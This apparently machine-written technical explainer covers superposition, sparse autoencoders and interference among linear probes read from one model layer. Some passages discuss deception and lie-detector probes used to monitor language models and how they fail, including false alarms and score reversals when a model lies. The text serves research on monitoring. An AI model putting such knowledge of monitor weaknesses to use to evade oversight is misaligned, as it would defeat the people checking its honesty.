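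This limits how flexible a design can be, but a particular function may need fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a one-layer construction that computes all m(m − 1)/2 pairs at once with far fewer neurons than pairs. As Shi and colleagues describe it, each neuron adds up a random subset of the concepts, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only when at least two of its concepts are present. A linear probe checks a pair by averaging the neurons connected to both concepts. Other active concepts sometimes activate these neurons too, but rarely if s is small.

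If the input concepts already overlap, the required width grows roughly as √m for a fixed s, while the number of pairs grows as m². But a width that grows slowly can still be very large. In the simpler version, where each input concept has its own coordinate, the width grows as the eighth power of log m. For a million concepts, that is about 25 billion before any constant factor, far wider than any real layer.

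Training doesn't necessarily find such solutions. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about small networks trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues' network had a lower error than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which they took as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to an unintended linear mixing of the inputs in the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the task without the mixing and found that, with squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, which gives large errors more weight, the network spread each input over 5 to 7 shared neurons and handled all the inputs approximately.

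The capacity theorems do not account for the number of neurons in the next layer, which also limits how many concepts can be read individually. Garg and colleagues point out that this layer applies only one linear probe per neuron. If a layer stores a million concepts and the next has 16,384 neurons, fewer than 2 percent of the concepts can have their own neuron. The rest can affect the next layer only through neurons that respond to weighted mixtures. Garg and colleagues take this to suggest that later layers do more than extract individual concepts, but how several layers might share the work remains open.

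## Do trained language models hold more concepts than dimensions?

The capacity theorems start from a list of concepts, but nobody has such a list for a trained language model. Researchers have to infer the concepts from the activations, and the number they find depends on their method and on what they count as one concept. The best evidence suggests that some models hold more concepts than dimensions, but it comes from models that turn a whole text into one vector, not from the layers of models that generate text.

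### What would count as more than d concepts?

Counting every property that a linear probe can read gives no useful answer. If probes can read "about a cat" and "happy", they can also read any weighted sum of the two, such as twice the first value minus the second. So if any function from texts to numbers counts as a concept, even a two-dimensional layer holds infinitely many.

A stricter requirement is that the concepts vary in more than d independent ways, meaning that the covariance matrix of their values has rank above d. The three languages stored in a plane don't meet this requirement, because any two of their values determine the third. Checking it requires knowing the concepts' values. Prieto and colleagues could count 4,595 recovered words in a network with 800 dimensions only because they had supplied the words. Shi and colleagues define a more general measure, the number of concepts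 recovered per dimension for a given type of decoder, permitted error and distribution of concept values. In a trained model the true concepts are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them first.

### Dictionaries larger than the layer

Most estimates come from sparse autoencoders, which learn a list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuild each activation from a small number of them. Many neurons in one layer of a small language model responded to unrelated inputs, so Anthropic (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer's activations into more dictionary entries than the layer had neurons. Some entries responded to DNA sequences and others to legal language. Anthropic later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, with up to 34 million entries. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and entries with similar directions responded to Alcatraz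 and other places in San Francisco.

A large number of interpretable dictionary entries is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers choose the dictionary's size before training, often at 32 times the layer's dimension. Finding 50,000 interpretable entries in a dictionary of 70,000 doesn't show that the model has 50,000 concepts, since a larger dictionary might have given more. Entries that reappear when the dictionary size, the training data or the model changes would be better evidence.

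### A theory in which the concepts are unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out what autoencoders should find if a model does have a fixed set of concepts. They assume that every activation is h = Az, where at most s of the m values are positive and the rest are zero. The write directions have length one, and for some γ above zero,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

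for every list v with at most 2s nonzero values. (The bars denote length.) This is a more robust version of the earlier condition that every 2s write directions are linearly independent, and it allows m to be much larger than d.

Now suppose that a rival dictionary of the same kind also rebuilds every activation exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that it must be identical to the original, apart from the order of its entries, in any of these cases:

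- It has m entries and uses at most s at a time.
- It always uses fewer than s entries at a time.
- It has fewer than m entries and always uses fewer than 2s at a time.

The last case can't occur, since a dictionary with fewer entries can't be identical to the original. A dictionary with even one fewer entry must therefore use at least 2s entries on some input. The number of concepts can then be defined as the size of the smallest exact dictionary that uses fewer than 2s entries on every input.

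Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the example of someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the combination, "sidewalktree", would save effort on most days. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree".

The proof links each original direction to the rival entries needed to rebuild it. If the rival always uses fewer than 2s entries, every group of original directions is linked to at least as many entries as it has members. By Hall's theorem, a standard result about matchings, each original direction can then be paired with a different rival entry, so the rival has at least m entries.

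The theorem requires every set of s concepts to occur together, with widely varying values. Real concepts don't meet this requirement, because many combinations never occur. The theorem also does not show that a model has such a set of concepts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption behind it.

### Why common concepts should come first

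An autoencoder in practice may have far fewer entries than the model has concepts, and it rebuilds activations only approximately. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which concept i is active, and let T(N) be the sum of these shares over all concepts except the N most common. An autoencoder with N entries recovers every concept for which

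pᵢ ≥ C × T(N),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on N or m. Adding entries makes T(N) smaller, so a larger autoencoder should keep the common concepts and add rarer ones. The theorem assumes that the autoencoder's error is within a constant factor of the minimum, that it uses the right number of entries at a time, and that no concept almost always accompanies another.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common concept has a share proportional to 1/i², T(N) is roughly proportional to 1/N, and the theorem guarantees a number of concepts proportional to √N. For 4,096 entries, that is 64 times an unknown constant. Autoencoders recovered a much larger fraction in Peng and colleagues' simulations.

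### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2, which has 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which has 4,096. Both are embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The team trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 entries on the vectors for 90 million texts. They counted two entries from different autoencoders as a match if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, and allowed each entry only one match. Two random directions in this many dimensions would almost never have a cosine close to 0.7.

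In the autoencoders with 4,096 entries, 72.6 percent of the directions for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger autoencoders. When Peng and colleagues compared the inputs that activated the entries instead of their directions, the figures were 59.7 percent for Gemini and 66.4 percent for Nemotron. Common entries were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

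This supports the idea of stable concepts but doesn't by itself show that there are more of them than dimensions. There are about 2,970 persistent directions for Gemini and 2,840 for Nemotron, fewer than the number of dimensions in each case.

Two other results exceed the number of dimensions. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 entries on different selections of the data, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets that were not. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched across selections, which is at least 4,260 directions. Nearly as many matched when they counted only pairs in which neither entry had another possible partner, so near-duplicates don't explain the result. They also compared the two models' largest autoencoders and found about 11,000 pairs of entries whose values had a correlation of at least 0.7 across texts, including entries for mechanical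 bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch.

The matches could partly reflect the texts rather than the models. If many texts are about milkvetch, an autoencoder may group them together given any reasonable set of text vectors. As a baseline, Peng and colleagues used principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variation. At most 15 percent of these matched across data selections, with a median of 1 percent. This rules out the simplest explanation, that similar data make any method return similar directions. A harder test would use vectors that record only which words a text contains. Peng and colleagues also leave the residual streams of language models for future work.

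### When one concept splits into several

Larger autoencoders often split a broad entry into narrower ones, which makes the count look arbitrary. In the 4,096-entry autoencoder for Gemini, one entry responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. The largest autoencoder had separate entries for these.

Peng and colleagues reply that a broad concept should return once there is room for both it and the narrow ones. They tracked the prefix "a" and the longer prefixes "ab", "ap" and "as". With 512 entries, one entry responded to at least 88 percent of the examples of each longer prefix. With 2,048 entries, the one closest to "a" responded to 24 to 39 percent of them, because other entries each combined "a" with a particular second letter. With 131,072 entries, one for "a" again responded to at least 93 percent, and each longer prefix also had its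 own entry.

The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use more entries at a time, so splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active entries. Overlap between directions also depended on the autoencoder. Among 22 entries for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 in an autoencoder with 32,768 entries to 0.008 in one with 131,072. Some of the overlap between fitted directions may therefore come from entries that mix a shared concept with a specific one, and the same mixing could contribute to the overlap among the 1,036 alignment directions.

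Another objection is that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn different dictionary entries, as Paulo and Belrose found. Under Peng and colleagues' account, the dictionaries should still agree on common concepts, but a dictionary with too few entries can fill its remaining places in many ways. This is plausible, but much of a single dictionary may then depend on chance, so it would be a mistake to count all of its entries as the model's concepts.

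### Nearly random directions that look interpretable

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations with known concepts. They represented 3,200 concepts as random directions in 100 dimensions and activated 20 on average per input. When some concepts were more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the concepts, nearly all among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong directions.

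The fourth type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest values on each input. It recovered 43 percent of the concepts, and 99.9 percent when all concepts were equally common. Peng and colleagues used this type, and their theory predicts the bias toward common concepts. The test is also hard, because compressed sensing needs on the order of s log(m/s) dimensions, which here is about 100 before the constant factor, so the 100 dimensions leave little or no room to spare.

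Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions on real language models, where the true concepts are unknown. In the first version, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, called "soft-frozen", each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The third fixed the read directions instead. The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries with 73,728 entries.

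The soft-frozen version scored close to the ordinary one on every measure. It explained 79 percent of the variance, and the ordinary version explained 85 percent. In the interpretability test, one language model described an entry from the passages that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which other passages would activate it. The predictions were 88 percent accurate for soft-frozen entries and 90 percent for ordinary ones. The two versions also scored similarly on detecting concepts with a single entry and on editing facts.

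But a soft-frozen direction can change more during training than "nearly random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other chosen direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Completely frozen directions did worse, explaining only 58 percent of the variance, but in some settings they still detected concepts as well as ordinary ones, with an accuracy of 70 percent. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

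So we can't infer how many concepts a model has from the number of interpretable entries, because nearly random directions can give a similar number. Matching across autoencoders is a harder test. If two soft-frozen directions start from unrelated random values and both move as far as they can toward the same concept, their cosine is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

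### Circles and directions with several meanings

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. For example, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a ring in language models. In an idealized version, seven unit vectors lie in a plane, about 51 degrees apart. A probe along Monday's vector gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative values for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Monday, and the same threshold works for each other day's probe.

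The same activations in the ring fit two descriptions. In the first, the ring holds seven yes-or-no concepts in two dimensions. Since every text in this example mentions exactly one day, the seven values vary in six independent ways, which is still more than two. In the second, the ring holds one two-dimensional concept, the position in the week, and needs no superposition.

Peng and colleagues argue that such shapes are compatible with separate concepts. Suppose each day has its own orthogonal direction, and a text about Monday also weakly activates the directions for Sunday and Tuesday. The activations then form a loop. In the embedding models they studied, small sets of autoencoder entries recovered similar shapes for dates and colors. This shows that separate directions can describe a curve, but not that the model uses them separately. Testing that would require changing the activation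 and checking whether later layers respond to individual days or to the position on the loop.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors in which each vector steered toward one task but their sum steered toward an unrelated one. If a vector's effect depends on its length and on what else is present, the number of directions needn't equal the number of concepts. But Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects, and ordinary texts may never produce similar activations. He accepts that linear probes and steering often work well.

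### What clean neurons would imply

In late 2026, several researchers challenged another common argument for superposition, that individual neurons respond to unrelated things. They studied the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, which read from and write to the residual stream. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, considered each neuron's positive and negative activations, or "poles", separately and estimated that about 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs.

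He also trained an image network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. Single neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones. This suggests that a network short of space may drop fine distinctions rather than store them in overlapping directions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and it added "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that a model's computation can be described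 as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder entries.

These findings also depend on what counts as one concept. Cammarata says his percentages change depending on how he treats weak activations and closely related meanings. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to his essay, groups a neuron's activations by their role in the computation and still finds some neurons with several unrelated roles. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) plans a separate labeling study to test the 90 percent estimate.

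Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't settle how many concepts a layer holds. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates that question from how many concepts each neuron responds to, and the rotation example showed that neurons can respond to several concepts even when the concepts' directions are orthogonal. Conversely, a layer whose neurons each respond to one concept may still store further concepts in combinations of neurons. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately also allows some superposition, because if they represent unrelated concepts, the neuron stores two concepts in one dimension, like the opposite pairs in the toy models.

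Clean neurons may even imply superposition in the residual stream. Each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). An MLP block in Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, but the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so at most 5,120 of these vectors can be linearly independent. If most of the neurons represented different concepts, a single block would write several times more concepts into the stream than the stream has dimensions. It would write fewer if many neurons represented the same concept.

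In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. She argues that compression is needed much more in the stream and that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. She also cites a method that splits a model's trained weights into components and finds fewer active components than neurons in the MLP blocks. This result fits her view, but it is indirect evidence about the stream.

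Every neuron probably doesn't write a separate concept for later layers to read, because too many neurons are in use at once. For 23 models, inneratom-ai measured how many of the most active neurons are needed on each token to keep prediction loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000, or roughly 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, and its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. In the earlier estimate for random directions, linear probes produced thousands of false alarms with only 200 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions. So either many neurons contribute to the same concept, or later layers use the neurons' combined effect without reading each one separately.

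## What happens when many concepts are read from the same layer?

Overlap between concepts causes practical problems when you run several probes on one layer, even if the layer could hold more concepts. A probe's score can rise because of a concept other than its own, and alarms from overlapping probes partly repeat the same information. The several available remedies all have drawbacks, and one common remedy can make good probes worse.

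### Two overlapping probes

Suppose a company checks a chatbot's replies for honesty and politeness. It uses one linear probe for "dishonest" and one for "rude". The write directions are the earlier (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each probe uses its own write direction as its weights. If the concepts have values z₁ and z₂, the scores are

dishonesty: z₁ + 0.6z₂, and rudeness: 0.6z₁ + z₂.

When an honest reply becomes rude, its dishonesty score rises from 0 to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, both alarms go off whenever a reply is rude, dishonest or both. Because the two alarms always go off together, the second adds no information. If dishonesty and rudeness each occur independently in 10 percent of replies, then 19 percent of replies set off both alarms. About 53 percent of those replies are dishonest, and about 5 percent are both dishonest and rude.

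A threshold of 0.8 would classify all four combinations correctly, but it leaves less room for noise. A very rude reply with z₂ = 1.5 would still score 0.9 for dishonesty.

Several probes for the same concept also give less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose k probes all measure dishonesty equally well, and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ. Averaging their scores then reduces noise only as much as averaging

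k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

probes with unrelated noise. If the noise is equally large in every direction, ρ is the cosine between two probes' weights. At a cosine of 0.6, two probes count as 1.25, and no number of them counts as more than 1.67.

Estimating this for real probes requires the correlations between their scores. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) measures them at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT for probes aimed at different types of deception. It interprets positive correlations as a sign of similar mechanisms, but shared noise or a shared interfering concept would produce them too.

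Probes that researchers use have this problem. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, tests deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on replies that contain falsehoods but no intent to deceive. In these replies, the model is sarcastic, plays a game of giving wrong answers, speaks as a medieval peasant, or recites or translates a deceptive line from the prompt. The probes often wrongly flag these replies as deceptive.

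A deception probe may have learned a neighboring concept, such as falsehood. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some "deception" probes are effectively trained as lie detectors, and that the mix of training data affects how well a probe separates its concept from others. In the extreme case, two concepts have identical labels throughout the training data. For example, if the model always answers truthfully in that data, a probe for "this answer is true" may instead learn "the model will give this answer", and its scores will be reversed when the model lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training truth probes on deceptive contexts as well. Without that training, a score below chance doesn't show that the activation no longer encodes whether the answer is true.

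### The Isolation to Entanglement experiments

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well common methods separate concepts when the labels are known. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labeled each for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain), which have 11 possible values in total. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

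To correlate positive sentiment with science, they oversampled sentences that were both positive and about science until the two labels had a chosen correlation, from 0 to 1. They left the concepts uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences, so a method that failed to separate them would do worse there.

They applied the methods to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B without changing either model. The supervised method was a logistic probe for each value. The others were four kinds of sparse autoencoder, including the TopK type and a "sparse shift" type that learns from differences between the activations of two sentences. The sparse shift type used the final layer, and the other methods used the middle layers. For comparison, they tested published autoencoders trained on ordinary text, an untrained autoencoder and individual neurons. Each method's score was the correlation between a concept's label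 and the best single probe or dictionary entry, averaged over concepts.

Probes scored highest, usually by a wide margin, until the training correlation reached about 0.9. Their scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then declined, dropping sharply at 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders started lower but stayed steady even at a correlation of 1. The results were similar when Mueller and colleagues correlated the past tense with the passive voice instead. Moderate correlations in the training data therefore barely lowered the probes' scores, at least for these simple concepts.

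Most dictionary entries were informative about only one concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten entries. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering with one entry would change only one concept. For each concept value, they took the entry that correlated best with it and set that entry's activation to five times its maximum. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every value changed.

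Steering usually had the intended effect, but it changed other concepts too. Mueller and colleagues defined selectivity as the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder, model and training correlation. A selectivity of 0.5 means the side effects add up to twice the intended effect. There are seven to nine other values, so the average side effect is about a quarter of the size of the intended effect.

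Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. As the training correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average selectivity of TopK autoencoders fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma. Choosing entries by their estimated influence on the final-layer probes made the effects larger but slightly less selective.

Interactions between entries don't explain the side effects either. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two entries at once, the result almost exactly equaled the sum of the two separate effects (R² of 0.98 to 1.00). They call such entries disjoint, but the test only shows that the effects add up, not that the entries affect separate outputs.

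Suppose one entry raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2 and of "science" by 1, while another raises them by 1 and 2. Using both entries raises both log-odds by 3, so the effects are perfectly additive even though each entry changes both concepts. If the effects also scaled with steering strength, using the first entry at strength 2 and the second at strength −1 would raise "positive" by 3 and leave "science" unchanged. Mueller and colleagues did not test such combinations.

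The final-layer probes may account for some of the apparent side effects. Mueller and colleagues argue that they don't, because each probe predicted the other concepts only at chance. But a probe can overlap with another concept and still predict it only at chance. In the chatbot example with a threshold of 0.8, the dishonesty alarm goes off for every dishonest reply and no honest one. If all four combinations of dishonesty and rudeness are equally common, the alarm predicts rudeness at chance, even though rudeness adds 0.6 to its score. Steering far beyond ordinary activations could reveal such overlaps. The experiments covered only four concepts in two small models, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

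### Balancing the data and fitting probes together

One way to separate probes is to balance their training data. The company would collect honest and dishonest replies in both polite and rude versions. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, but balancing every pair of concepts requires far fewer. The Plackett–Burman design, a standard experimental design, does this for up to 11 concepts with 12 combinations.

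Writing and checking the examples still takes work. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used between 360 and 600 hand-labeled validation examples for each of four concepts. The same model and prompt generated all examples of a concept so that differences in style would not reveal the label, but the paper warns that subtle patterns may still do so.

If a model's directions for "dishonest" and "rude" overlap, a difference-of-means probe for "dishonest" would respond to rudeness even when the training data is balanced. Logistic regression can choose a direction that reduces this interference, but it can also introduce interference. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use a second concept even when its own concept is enough for perfect accuracy. The second concept only has to help on the examples closest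 to the decision boundary.

To see how, suppose the first coordinate measures dishonesty and the second measures rudeness. The training activations are

- (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5) for dishonest replies
- (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5) for honest replies.

The sign of the first coordinate always separates the two groups correctly, and the second coordinate averages zero in both. The boundary farthest from both groups still has weights (1, 0.5), because using the second coordinate increases the distance to the nearest example from 1 to 1.12. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights converges to the same direction. If a dishonest but extremely polite reply has activation (1, −3), its score is −0.5, so the probe labels it honest. The difference of means, (4, 0), ignores rudeness.

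Fitting the probes jointly changes the result only if the training objective links them, as Erogullari and colleagues do by penalizing the cosines between concept directions. A small penalty slightly raised average accuracy in their image classifier, but a very large one sharply lowered it because the directions became orthogonal without detecting their concepts. Among individual concepts, detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young".

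Erogullari and colleagues also tested whether the adjusted directions were better for removing a concept. They added a timestamp to 40 percent of photos of blond people and 0.5 percent of other photos, so that a blond-hair classifier would learn to rely on it. They then added a white box to half of the stamped photos and a tenth of the rest. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction helped slightly on stamped photos but greatly reduced accuracy on clean ones, while removing the adjusted direction worked well on both.

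*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) jointly fits two orthogonal subspaces, one for the concept to remove and one for the concept to keep. The method outperformed earlier removal methods on two image datasets and one text dataset. It requires labels for both concepts and assumes that their subspaces are orthogonal.

Requiring orthogonal probes can also increase noise. The earlier exact probes, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), are not orthogonal. If the layer has a spare third dimension, the probes (1, −0.75, 0.97) and (0, 1.25, 0.97) are nearly orthogonal and still read both concepts exactly, but they multiply the noise by 1.58 instead of 1.25.

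### Unmixing and orthogonalizing

If the overlaps are known, the company can correct the scores without refitting the probes. In the chatbot example, the corrected dishonesty score is

(dishonesty score − 0.6 × rudeness score)/0.64.

A reply that is only rude has raw scores of 0.6 and 1, which give a corrected score of 0. This exact unmixing is equivalent to using the pseudoinverse, so it amplifies noise. It also depends on the estimated overlap. If the company estimated the overlap as 0.5, the correction would use 0.5 and 0.75 in place of 0.6 and 0.64 and give 0.13 instead of 0. Concepts missing from the list would still interfere.

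Orthogonalizing the probes one after another, known as the Gram–Schmidt method, seems simpler. It leaves the first probe unchanged, subtracts from the second its component along the first, and continues in this way. The result depends on the order:

| Method | Effect of rudeness on dishonesty score | Effect of dishonesty on rudeness score | Noise in each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own write directions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 and 1 |
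| Orthogonalized, dishonesty first | 0.6 | 0 | 1 and 1.25 |
| Orthogonalized, rudeness first | 0 | 0.6 | 1.25 and 1 |
| Exact unmixing | 0 | 0 | 1.25 and 1.25 |

Every probe is scaled so that its response to its own concept is 1. Orthogonalizing removes interference from the second probe but not the first. It can also introduce interference into probes that had none. Applied to the exact probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), it turns the second into (0.6, 0.8), which responds to dishonesty again.

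The subtraction can also remove meaning that two concepts share. In Qwen3-8B, the directions for warmth and empathy had a cosine of 0.943, so removing warmth from the empathy direction leaves only 11 percent of its squared length. The remainder measures how empathy differs from warmth. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses the angles between separately trained probes to study how moral concepts relate, and orthogonalizing the probes would erase that information.

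Gram–Schmidt also removes the evidence about whether the original directions were orthogonal. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies it to probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The largest cosine after the correction is 0.069, and the paper concludes that orthogonality is a property of the model. But the procedure makes any linearly independent directions orthogonal, so only the cosines before the correction could support this conclusion.

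Removing concepts from the activations is riskier still. One method fits a probe for a concept, ablates the probe's direction and repeats with a new probe. If the first probe has weights (1, 0.5), the first round already removes some information about rudeness. After d rounds with linearly independent probes, nothing is left of the activations. Kumar and colleagues found that the more strongly the unwanted concept correlated with a classifier's main task, the more the method damaged performance on that task, until the classifier was only guessing.

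### Giving each concept its own axis

Unlike the preceding methods, which change the probes, the scores or the saved activations, concept whitening changes the network so that chosen concepts line up with separate coordinates. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace one of the network's normalization layers with a module that first centers the activations at zero and whitens them, so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. The module then rotates the activations so that example images of concept j have the largest possible average value on coordinate j. Training alternates between improving the network's performance on its main task and adjusting the rotation.

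Chen and colleagues added whitening to trained image classifiers with only one more pass through the training data, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In ResNet18, they measured the ratio of the similarity between activations for different concepts to the similarity within each concept. Whitening with seven concepts lowered this ratio from 0.94 to 0.35. Training the network to classify the same concepts without whitening lowered it only to 0.85.

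The rotation is a d × d matrix, so at most d concepts can have their own axis. The method also requires retraining the network, so it is unsuitable for monitoring an existing model as it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing all correlation may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky".

The loss from this is small unless the concepts are strongly correlated. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.5, two uncorrelated axes can each have a correlation of 0.97 with their own concept. If the concepts have a correlation of 0.9, the highest correlation both axes can reach is 0.85. Chen and colleagues suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes and removing correlations only between groups.

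### Sparse decoding and reading several layers

A decoder that infers all concepts together can separate them without giving each its own axis, if few are active at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests this on artificial activations with known write directions. In its smallest example, three concepts share two dimensions. The training data includes the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A linear probe for the first concept can learn to rely on the second, and it then fails when the first and third appear together.

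One experiment compared linear probes with FISTA, an iterative method that searches for a sparse list of concept values to approximately rebuild each activation. When FISTA was given the true write directions, it was about 97 percent accurate on withheld combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92 percent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 percent for linear probes. With many more concepts, it learned poor directions and was less accurate than the probes. Ordinary sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size.

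On real activations, FISTA was only slightly more accurate than the other methods. Its accuracy averaged 95.8 percent across eight text classification tasks in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 95.6 percent for linear probes and 94.6 percent for a TopK autoencoder. None of these tasks had held-out combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural language benchmark that does. FISTA also must solve a new optimization problem for every activation, whereas a linear probe needs only one inner product.

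Another option is to read different concepts from different layers. Two concepts that overlap in one layer may overlap less in another, and some concepts become readable only in later layers. In Chen and colleagues' image network, the "airplane" axis picked out mainly pale objects on blue backgrounds in the second layer, but airplanes in the sixteenth.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) chooses a layer separately for each of six concepts, including truthfulness, deceptiveness and formal style, by training a probe at six depths and keeping the best. Each probe combines activations from several tokens. On fresh data, the probes rank a positive example above a negative one 71 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the concept, with the lowest rate for deceptiveness. Choosing the best of six results tends to overstate accuracy, so the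 final test must use data not used to make the choice.

Reading two layers together gives 2d coordinates, so up to 2d probe directions can be linearly independent. The useful information may not double, because in a residual stream the later activation is the earlier one plus whatever the layers in between added, and what they added may partly repeat what was already there.

### Checking a set of probes

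Someone who plans to use many probes together can check them in three steps:

1. **Compute the singular values.** Apply the earlier calculation to the probes' weights. For the original dishonesty and rudeness probes, the singular values are 1.26 and 0.63. If there are at most d probes, a value near zero means that they are nearly dependent and that exact unmixing would be very noisy.
2. **Measure every probe's response to every concept.** Rewrite replies so that only one concept changes, and record the average change in each score. Then divide by the probe's response to its own concept.
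3. **Test rare combinations.** Collect polite lies and rude truths, and report the errors for each combination separately.

The singular values depend on the layer's coordinates, so it also helps to check how the probes' scores correlate on ordinary inputs. If the probes' weights look well separated but their scores are almost perfectly correlated, the inputs may lack the combinations of concepts needed to tell them apart.

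For m concepts, the table of responses has m² entries but requires only m sets of rewritten replies, because every probe can run on the same activations. Even small entries matter if many concepts are active at once. Recording scores rather than accuracies avoids the earlier problem, where a probe predicted rudeness at chance but still responded to it. The rewritten replies need checking, since making a reply ruder may also make it shorter or more direct.

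For the third step, forty concepts give 1,560 combinations of one present and one absent concept. It makes sense to start with pairs that have large entries in the table or that often occur together in the training data. The probes' directions and thresholds must stay fixed during these tests, because refitting them for each combination would hide failures. Overall accuracy can also hide failures. If 95 percent of the test replies have common combinations, a probe can fail on all the rest and still be 95 percent accurate.

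Probes also need to be tested on enough examples of rare combinations. If a probe raises no false alarms on 300 randomly chosen rude but honest replies, we can be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate on such replies is below about 1 percent. A chatbot that produces 10,000 such replies a day could still trigger up to 100 false alarms daily.
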